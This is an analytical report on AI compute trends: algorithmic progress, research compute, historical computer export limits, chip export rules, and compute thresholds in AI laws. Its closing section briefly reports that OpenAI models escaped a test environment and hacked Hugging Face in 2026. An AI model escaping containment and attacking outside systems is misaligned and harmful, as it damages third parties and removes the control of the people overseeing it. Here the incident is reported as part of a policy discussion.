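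The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov noted that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. He had guessed that some earlier Opus models took 3 × 10^26 operations in an 8-bit format, and he halved his estimate of the hardware after the disclosure. He also suggested that one of them, Opus 4.8, may have been trained partly using Mythos 5. If so, the operations counted for Opus 4.8 alone could understate the computing behind its abilities.

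The disclosure also covers only one company. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he cannot see their figures. Other developers' strongest models may therefore have needed much larger training runs.

### Did algorithms dominate?

Whether algorithms contributed more than compute depends on which growth rates one combines. The table splits growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, assuming training compute grows 4.4-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold.

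| | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | 13-fold | 26-fold |
| Share from better algorithms | 43% | 55% |
| Share from cheaper hardware | 13% | 10% |
| Share from more spending and longer runs | 44% | 35% |

On these figures, algorithms were the largest factor only at the higher rate, and then by a modest margin. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of progress. If training compute grew 4.4-fold a year, a 60% share would require algorithms to improve about ninefold a year, and an 80% share would require an implausible 375-fold improvement a year. Kaplan's statement is easier to accept for Anthropic alone, if most of its training runs grew more slowly than the industry's largest ones.

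Better evidence for his view comes from models that improved without any visible gain in pretraining. The measure of success in pretraining is loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

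The comparisons show that pretraining is a poor guide to the final model's capabilities, since reinforcement learning explains much of these gains. Reinforcement learning also uses computing, so the gains still depended on hardware. Radar Digital adds that the index results came from different test settings.

OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss, a logarithmic measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Capability scores did not accelerate nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. The loss figures alone do not show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how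 much from more computing.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example based on mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In the example, this design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

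Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore depend on hardware. Suppose someone discovers the method when the largest runs use 10^22 FLOP, and researchers measure its benefit after runs have grown a thousandfold. They will record a large gain in efficiency, most of which would not have appeared at the original scale.

Davidson argues that the distortion is minor when developers compare methods over short periods, and illustrates this with more invented numbers:

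| | Compute used by the new methods | Compute the old methods would need to match them | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model at full size | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3-fold |
| New methods at last year's size | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5-fold |

The company would report a 3.3-fold gain, but without a larger run, the gain would have been only 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the reported gain came from the larger run. Davidson wanted to judge whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed stock of hardware, and he concluded that this effect was unlikely to prevent it. The size of the effect is unknown, and he asks AI companies to publish the data needed to measure it.

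Scale matters more for estimates that span many years, such as those based on publicly released models. It also matters for smaller developers, who may gain much less from a published method than the company that invented it.

### Computing spent on answers

Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when it answers a question. A reasoning model can solve a harder problem by producing thousands more tokens, which adds nothing to the compute counted for its pretraining or reinforcement learning.

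This helps explain why capabilities can rise while training runs stay modest. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running a benchmark had stayed level or risen, even though the price of reaching any given score was falling steeply. New models were larger and reasoned at greater length, and some cost thousands of dollars to run through SWE-bench Verified. Earlier studies measured the price per token and found declines of up to a thousandfold a year, partly because they did not account for the extra tokens.

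A benchmark record may reflect a willingness to pay more for each answer. Better price-performance lets customers buy longer reasoning for the same money.

### Research compute

Finding better methods takes a lot of computing. Researchers test ideas by training models, most of which they never release, and these experiments don't count towards the final model's training compute. Anthropic could therefore use only a small fraction of its computing to train each Claude model, even if much of its progress comes from experiments run on the rest.

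METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with research. METR based these estimates on an 11-week study of the company between August and October 2026, in which its staff examined data on models, compute and employees and interviewed about 15 people (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

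The estimate of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica reports that the result varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

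Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that ruling out training compute does not rule out research compute. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

**pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI doubles research labour, the pace rises only 1.46-fold if the company keeps its research compute the same, but doubles if research compute doubles too. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers can test twice as many ideas has good reason to give them twice as much compute. On that assumption, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's figure of 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute.

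The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is that he infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. Chip rents rose sharply in 2026, and research had to compete for chips with training and a fast-growing number of customers, so Anthropic may have added less research compute than he assumes. If it added none, AI would have had to multiply research labour 3.5-fold to double the pace, and would account for the whole speedup, which he attributes partly to compute.

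Anthropic's total spending makes a large increase in research compute plausible. If research compute grew fourfold in a year, as spending did, the formula would give a 1.87-fold increase in pace from that alone. But the company's spending had been growing quickly for years before its progress accelerated, so by the same formula the pace should have increased earlier. Something must have offset the earlier growth, perhaps that each further improvement was harder to find.

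Data on how developers allocate compute could resolve part of the argument. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among the figures developers should publish. A record going back to 2024 would show whether research compute grew as Tadepalli expects. It would not settle whether to credit the compute or AI, because AI may be the reason the extra experiments were worth running.

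### What hardware still predicts

Algorithmic progress causes larger errors in price-performance forecasts than in forecasts based on the largest training runs. Suppose a forecaster knows how much computing an ability requires with today's methods and calculates that hardware will provide that much in ten years. Better methods shorten the wait by an amount that depends on which trend the forecaster used.

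| Hardware trend behind the ten-year forecast | Wait if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Wait if algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, 4.4-fold a year | 5.7 years | 4.5 years |
| Computing per dollar on a fixed budget, 1.4-fold a year | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |

For a developer with a fixed budget, better algorithms therefore matter several times as much as cheaper chips. DeepSeek-V3 fits this pattern, since it arrived at least three years before hardware prices alone would have made it possible.

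The size of the largest training run is still a better guide than price-performance to when a new ability will first appear, but it has become less reliable. If Anthropic reached the frontier with runs below 10^26 FLOP, the developer with the largest run doesn't necessarily have the best model. The total computing power a company controls is probably more informative, because it also covers experiments and answering questions.

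Hardware still matters when methods improve, because developers use it to find better methods. If research compute contributes as much as Greenblatt's formula implies, a long shortage of chips or electricity would slow algorithmic progress as well as limit the size of training runs. In that case, a forecaster who extended the sixfold trend unchanged through the shortage would overestimate progress.

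## What happened to earlier legal limits set by computer speed?

For decades the United States and its allies tried to keep fast computers out of certain countries by requiring a licence to sell them any machine above a set speed. Mass-market computers kept catching up with the limit, and between 1994 and 2002 the US government raised it nearly a thousandfold. No limit lasted much longer than four years. Since October 2022 the US has set similar limits on AI chips, and Nvidia has responded with chips that fall just below them.

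### From named machines to a number

In 1949 the US and its allies founded CoCom, a committee that coordinated limits on exports to the Soviet bloc. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, reports that nearly every computer sale to a communist country needed approval until the mid-1980s. By then manufacturers around the world were making personal computers by the million, and officials had no practical way to track them. In January 1985 the US lifted controls on the first of these, including IBM's PC-XT.

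The US kept its controls on supercomputers. In 1984 it agreed with Japan, the other main producer, to restrict about ten of the fastest machines. In 1988 it drafted a general definition of a supercomputer and set the threshold at 160 million FLOP/s, the theoretical speed of the Cray-1, which was already 12 years old.

In 1991 the two governments replaced their list of machines with a limit of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) on a measure called composite theoretical performance. The formula takes the number of operations each part of the computer can perform per second, adjusts for the length of the numbers, and combines the results into one score. It includes whole-number as well as decimal arithmetic, but one MTOPS is roughly a million FLOP/s. An official can calculate the score from the hardware specifications without running a program.

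| Date announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | New models had made the list of machines unworkable |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | To help US exporters; the US wanted 2,000, but Japan objected |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Machines up to this speed would be impossible to control by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Very rapid technical change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Similar machines were widely available |
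| August 2000 | 28,000 | Similar machines were widely available |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Buyers could link ordinary computers into fast clusters |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 processors would soon be widely available |

Most of these figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. In 1996 the US sorted countries into four tiers. From then on, the table shows the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers in those countries faced a lower limit until 2000.

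Between 1996 and 2002 the civilian limit rose a little over 70% a year. Coyle and Hampton found that CPU performance per dollar grew about 80% a year from 2000 to 2005 on work that could run on several processors. The limit therefore rose at roughly the pace of price-performance, but more slowly than the speed of the top supercomputer, which grew 94% a year.

### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and colleagues argued that a speed limit can work only between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot realistically keep from the countries they are worried about, whether imported or built there. A limit below that speed burdens sellers without stopping buyers. The ceiling is the lowest speed above the floor that some feared military use requires, and a limit above it lets through computers fast enough for that use.

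Falling prices raise the floor because cheaper machines are harder to track. Once a computer costs less than about half a million dollars, university and company departments can buy it from their own budgets. Manufacturers then sell it through dealers and no longer know where it goes. Estimates of how many machines a company could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. A second-hand market also develops, so the study assumed that governments lose control of a model about two years after its launch.

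Computers with several processors made this worse. A buyer could get a basic version, well under the legal speed limit, for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and add processor boards later without the manufacturer knowing. The fastest such machines set the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The study forecast that the floor would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

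To find the ceiling, the researchers asked military engineers how slow a computer could be and still do each job. Several uses, including developing submarine-detection sensors and radar imaging, needed 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS. Military weather forecasting needed at least 10,000. However, many of the roughly 600 research and testing uses in the study needed less than 1,000, so controls could no longer prevent them. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that designers had developed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS.

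In 1995 the usable range for a limit was thus about 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS, but Goodman and colleagues expected the lower end to reach the upper end within about two years. The next possible limit would be just under 10,000, which would mean giving up control over uses that needed less. Existing uses also tended to need less computing power as algorithms improved, although faster computers made new uses possible. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended a review at least once a year. The government set the civilian limit at 7,000 in January 1996 and left it there until July 1999.

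Peak capability determined how much computing lay above the floor. In June 1995, about half the machines on the TOP500 list were faster than the most powerful computer that the researchers considered uncontrollable. The study warned that controls would fail if the gap between the floor and the fastest machines closed, but the gap stayed wide. Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest computer in 2002, had a theoretical speed of about 41 trillion FLOP/s, over 200 times the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS.

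*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 follow-up by the Stanford researchers, concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. It had become hard to find a use that justified them, meaning one that was extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and impossible to carry out well on computers that anyone could get.

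### The desktop computer of 1999

In November 1997, Congress passed a law that made the limits slower to change. Companies had to notify the government before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and officials had ten days to object. The president could raise this level, but the change took effect only six months after a report to Congress.

In autumn 1999 Apple began selling the Power Mac G4, a single-processor desktop computer. *Export Controls* (1999), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, lists the 400 MHz version of its Motorola chip at 2,469 MTOPS, over 12 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1991. President Clinton had announced in July that the notification level would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but according to the Federal Register (1999), the government's official journal, the change would take effect about 180 days after he reported to Congress.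 MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) quotes an Associated Press report that there were more than 50 countries where Apple could not market the G4 until January.

The rule gave the government a chance to review certain exports, according to a statement at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, but it did not ban these sales outright. A civilian buyer could have received a G4 if no department objected within ten days, while a military buyer needed a licence. But reviewing individual sales makes much less sense for a desktop computer than for a supercomputer that sells a few dozen units.

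The limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers was below the floor from the start. Goodman and colleagues had put the floor at 4,000 or more in 1995, before the government chose 2,000. Officials could not explain that choice, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). The six-month delay made the G4 case worse, but a faster procedure would only have shortened the time the limit was out of date.

The new limits depended on what chip makers were about to sell. GAO noted that the 1999 limits of 6,500 and 12,300 roughly matched the scores of 6,250 and 12,251 that Intel expected for computers with four and eight of its processors due in July 2000. When the government announced another rise in February 2000, IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, called it "only a short-term fix" in *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export*, because faster mass-market chips were months away. By 2004 most new desktop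 computers scored 6,000 to 12,000.

### What the auditors found

GAO objected to the evidence for almost every increase in the limit. In 1998 GAO said the Stanford study had not shown that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study had not estimated what control would cost, and its criteria, such as the number of machines a company could track, were vague. GAO also found that third-tier countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from non-US suppliers without restrictions, because American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market.

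The ceiling was even less certain. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion audit with the same title, found that the government had not identified how countries of concern might use fast computers, or what speeds they would need, except for nuclear weapons. Without that information, officials could not judge whether a limit was worth enforcing, although they could judge whether it was enforceable. The later increases had the same weakness. The president's 1999 report to Congress acknowledged that the newly decontrolled computers had significant military uses, but it discussed the health of the US computer industry instead of the effect on national security.

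The rise to 190,000 MTOPS drew the strongest criticism. The government had named ten companies that would sell servers of this speed in early 2002, all with 32 Intel Itanium processors. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making one. Some others planned to do so in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. Officials had relied on what the industry told them and had not formally studied foreign supply. GAO added that the change would let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to build themselves.

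These audits show that the government sometimes raised the limit before it had to, but not that it could have kept the old limits for long. The G4 exceeded one limit within four years, and some of the companies in the 2002 audit were only a year or so late.

GAO also criticised the measure. MTOPS scores left out memory and mostly ignored how quickly processors exchanged data, so two machines with the same score could differ greatly in what they could do. The formula also gave no score for clusters, which are groups of separate computers working together on a network. The State Department argued in 2002 that clusters had made controls ineffective, but the Defense Department had concluded in an analysis that a cluster was not comparable to a single fast machine. Each view was right for some kinds of work, depending on how much the processors had to communicate. Still, by 2004 clusters made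 up more than half of the TOP500, so a country could build some of the world's fastest computers without importing a fast machine.

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that replaced CoCom, adopted a new measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more and is expressed in weighted trillions of FLOP/s. The US switched to it in 2006, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the government had not fully met the legal requirements for explaining the change.

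The new measure was better suited to scientific computing than to AI. A limit based on 64-bit speed would treat AMD's and Nvidia's best datacentre chips of 2025 very differently, although the two are nearly equal in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Did a moving limit buy time?

Even a limit that keeps rising can hold buyers back. Goodman and colleagues argued that effective controls force a country to spend more time and money, do without the manufacturer's support, or use an inferior design. In 2002, a third-tier buyer could freely import a machine of up to 190,000 MTOPS. Judging by the growth of the TOP500, a computer of that speed would have been the world's fastest in about 1995. The limit kept individual imported machines about seven years behind the world's fastest computer, but a buyer could narrow the gap by connecting several of them.

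The Soviet Union is the best historical case for export controls. Goodman and colleagues found few examples of Soviet-bloc countries secretly obtaining and using Western supercomputers. The most powerful Soviet machine in regular production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, reached 94 million FLOP/s with ten processors, less than a single Cray-1 had reached in 1976. But the Soviet microelectronics industry was weak, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the controls caused.

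In India, controls helped create a domestic alternative. The Indian Weather Bureau installed a Cray in 1986, but the conditions of the sale kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by these restrictions and by high prices, Indian engineers built their own machines from mass-market Western chips. In 1992 they introduced one with a theoretical speed of 1.5 billion FLOP/s, over seven times the limit then in force. The wide availability of these chips made this possible, and it was also why the floor was rising.

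Authorities also caught some violations late. After IBM computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million. Russia moved the machines to a civilian centre in 1999, after two years of negotiations. The controls probably caused some delay in the 1990s, but nobody measured how much. GAO found that the government had not studied most of the feared uses, so it is difficult to say how much the delay mattered.

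### Limits on chips since 2022

In October 2022 the US introduced limits for AI chips sold to China. It scores them by total processing performance:

**total processing performance = (trillions of operations per second) × (bits per number)**

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest score counts. Shorter numbers alone do not raise a chip's score, which is also true in Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025.

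Under the 2022 rule, exporters needed a licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were almost the same as its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. The H800, which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, was as fast as the H100 at AI arithmetic.

The US banned exports of both chips to China in 2023. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the criteria as of January 2025 also use performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. Without a density rule, a manufacturer could divide a powerful design into several small chips, each below the limit, and leave the buyer to connect them.

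| Controlled group | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Nvidia's H20 fell just outside these groups. Its score works out at about 2,380 from the gaps that Del Sozzo and colleagues report, and one of the limits begins at 2,400. In December 2025 the US approved sales of the much faster H200 to selected customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 as well suited to training large models.

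Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that this change could reduce the performance gap between Nvidia's best chip, the B300, and the best one it could export from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The gap would also have been 3.54 times under the 2022 rule, because the H800 and H200 have the same top arithmetic speed. The gap in performance per dollar is smaller, and would fall from 5.16 times to 2.57 times. A buyer limited to H20s could therefore match B300 performance for about five times the money, but would need 23.6 times as many chips, along with the networks and electricity to run them.

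These estimates compare theoretical speeds and ignore memory. They also assume that the controls work and that no company outside US control sells a comparable chip. By these measures the H200 is only slightly better than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so China already had access to a chip of similar speed. But Huawei could make only 5.3% as much as Nvidia in 2025, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a forecast of 2.2% for 2027. The floor for chips therefore depends on both how many a country can obtain and how fast each one is.

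Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such gaps last. They cite Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to stop rival industries in the United States and continental Europe. They accept that controls make computing harder and more expensive to obtain in the short term, and the forecast for Huawei suggests that these effects could last several years.

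Leaving the limit at 4,800 held Chinese buyers further behind the best chips with each new generation, until the US approved the H200. The B300 scores about 56,000, nearly 12 times the limit. An unchanged limit had a different effect in the 1990s. The fastest machines were also moving further above it, but ordinary computers were getting closer to it, and manufacturers had a strong interest in getting it raised.

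Export rules also leave a gap when a customer rents chips in another country instead of buying them. By November 2026 the US had extended its controls beyond hardware sales by restricting Chinese customers' remote use of Nvidia chips. The MTOPS limits and the chip limits both apply to the speed of a product, so a buyer can get around them by combining many slower products. A threshold on AI training counts the total operations a developer uses, so splitting the work among slower machines does not lower the count. However, nobody can determine that total from a product's specifications before a sale.

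## How do training-compute thresholds fare when the two trends separate?

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, mostly because developers' budgets grow and partly because computing gets cheaper. It also falls further below the largest training runs. In 2026 it turned out that the threshold in US state laws also missed some of the most capable models, which had used too little compute to reach it.

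### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act sets the lower of the two main thresholds, 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model above it counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new law.

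California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their safety procedures, which the law mostly lets them choose, and report certain incidents to the state.

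| Law or bill | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Published safety procedures, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 | Before Congress | Federal testing before release |

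Illinois has also enacted a law on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says SB 53 inspired both the New York and Illinois laws.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold into US policy by requiring developers to tell the federal government about training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a few weeks before xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26. The order's main threshold therefore probably never applied to a released model.

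### Two ways a fixed number goes wrong

The EU and American thresholds were both close to the frontier when governments chose them. GPT-4, which came out in 2023, used about twice as much training compute as the EU's threshold and a fifth as much as the American one.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.4-fold a year. If that continues, the largest run will use ten times as much compute as today's in 19 months, and about 1,600 times as much in five years. A threshold set at the size of today's largest run would by then cover many models well behind the frontier.

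Cheaper computing brings smaller developers up to the threshold, but much more slowly. Suppose a company can afford a tenth of the compute at the threshold and its budget stays flat. It will reach the threshold in 5.8 years if price-performance grows 49% a year, and in 8.1 years if it grows 33% a year. The old export limits on computers, measured in MTOPS, failed mainly in this way, as mass-market machines caught up with them.

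How a government can adjust a compute threshold depends on which trend is moving faster. If the frontier advances quickly while prices stall, the government can raise the threshold and still cover the leading developers, whose models are well above it. If prices fall while the frontier stalls, raising the threshold would exempt the models that originally worried legislators, even though those models would be no less dangerous than before. Leaving the threshold unchanged would mean regulating a growing number of smaller developers.

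### What a run at the threshold costs

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. That is 32,000 chips for 90 days, or about two weeks on all of xAI's Colossus. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth as many chip-hours.

| Rent for an H100, per hour | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $119 million | $12 million |
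| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $165 million | $16 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $192 million | $19 million |
| $3.53 (median advertised rate, October 2026) | $248 million | $25 million |
| October 2030, if operations per dollar grow 33% a year from $2.74 | $61 million | $6 million |
| October 2030, if they grow 49% a year | $39 million | $4 million |

The contract rents give the cleanest comparison, because the other two cover different kinds of deal. They rose 38% in five months, which added $46 million to the cost of reaching 10^26. Hardware progress of 49% a year would take almost ten months to offset that rise. Switching to newer chips would not have avoided it. At early December's B200 rents, the same run would have cost $184 million on SemiAnalysis's index and $248 million on Ornn's, assuming the same utilisation.

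During 2026, the thresholds became harder to reach for a developer on a fixed budget. The leading developers could still move further above the thresholds because their spending grew much faster than hardware rents. This separation of the two trends kept the law from applying to small companies for a while.

The estimates for 2030 assume that rents will follow price-performance, but they did not in 2026. The estimates also leave out experiments, failed attempts and staff.

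### How many models will cross?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (90% confidence intervals). Kumar and Manning projected the total compute developers would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years.

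Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projected the compute of the largest training run from how much a developer would spend on hardware, how much computing speed each dollar would buy, and how long training would last. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, with adjustments for how many cluster near the top. Randomly sampling models from this distribution gave an estimate of how many would exceed any chosen threshold.

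| Epoch AI's scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investors expect widespread automation | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

Most of this growth comes from investment. In the median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and investment in it grows about threefold, so investment accounts for about 72% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI used the same price-performance trend in all three scenarios because that trend had much less influence on the results. Even in the conservative scenario, where investment levels off, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises sixfold in three years.

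These counts may be too low because they include only "notable" models, those that are widely used, highly cited or otherwise important, and treat DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it as one. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models. The counts could instead be too high, because both projections rest on outside estimates of training compute, which Kaplan says have typically been too high for Anthropic's models.

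Whether a rising count is a problem depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to identify the few most advanced models, 235 is far too many. But a model that could help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a competitor trains a bigger one. If the danger begins at some fixed level of ability, the law should cover more models as more of them reach that level.

SB 53 mostly follows the frontier. Each year, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definition so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this as protection against scope creep, since cheaper computing and continued investment could bring more companies under the law than legislators intended. However, in the law's findings, reproduced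 in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and leaves that to later legislation.

### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the best-known defence of thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) gave them a fairly limited role. They argued that regulators should use compute to find models that deserve a closer look. Crossing the threshold might oblige a developer to notify the government and evaluate the model, and regulators would then decide which safety measures to require based on the results. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

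Training compute has practical advantages as a legal threshold. It is one number, and developers have to plan it in advance, so they know before training whether a law will apply. They can test for dangerous abilities only once they have a model. Compute also costs money, so a high enough threshold exempts most small companies and universities.

California's annual review uses similar criteria. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two but badly on the third. For example, outsiders have overestimated the compute used in Anthropic's training runs. An auditor could check the total against a developer's records, but the public doesn't have access to them.

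If a threshold is only a filter, missing a dangerous model is much worse than covering a harmless one. Covering a harmless model means some unnecessary paperwork and testing, but missing a dangerous one may mean that nobody outside the company examines it. That is a reason to set the threshold low, provided that the duties it triggers are light. The EU's threshold is low but triggers fairly heavy duties, although a developer can argue that its model should be exempt.

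### What the total leaves out

Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast to support compute thresholds. She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which came out less than a year earlier and had more than 20 times as many parameters.

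The gap between the two models is smaller in compute than in parameters, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. The usual estimate from parameters and tokens is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, a ratio of about five. That is still a large gain in under a year, and at that rate a model well below a threshold would soon match one just above it.

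Regulators could deal with steady gains in efficiency by lowering the number from time to time. A joint article by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind argued that this would not be enough, because developers had changed the way they used compute. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of the total. Training models to reason gives much larger gains per operation, at least so far. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a difficult science test on which GPT-4o had scored 48%, probably after less than 10% extra training compute. (The writers were not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also spent more computing on each answer.)

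Some of the compute behind a model may also be missing from the total. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took only 3% as much compute to train. Counting only the student's training therefore misses most of the compute that produced its abilities. Developers also use models to write training data, which accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU counts compute used to generate such data, but Biden's order did not. Neither covers the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

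Tools add to the problem after training ends. A coding program built around a model can give it access to files, databases and the web, and the model will then do much more with the same training compute.

The article suggested adding tests of what models can do, or regulating particular uses or whole organisations, but it didn't call for abandoning thresholds. Its writers expected the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the developers who spend the most on compute, and they noted that governments can compare compute across companies and audit it afterwards. Google DeepMind's models are subject to these laws, so its writers have an interest in the outcome, but their examples come mostly from other companies' published work.

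### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

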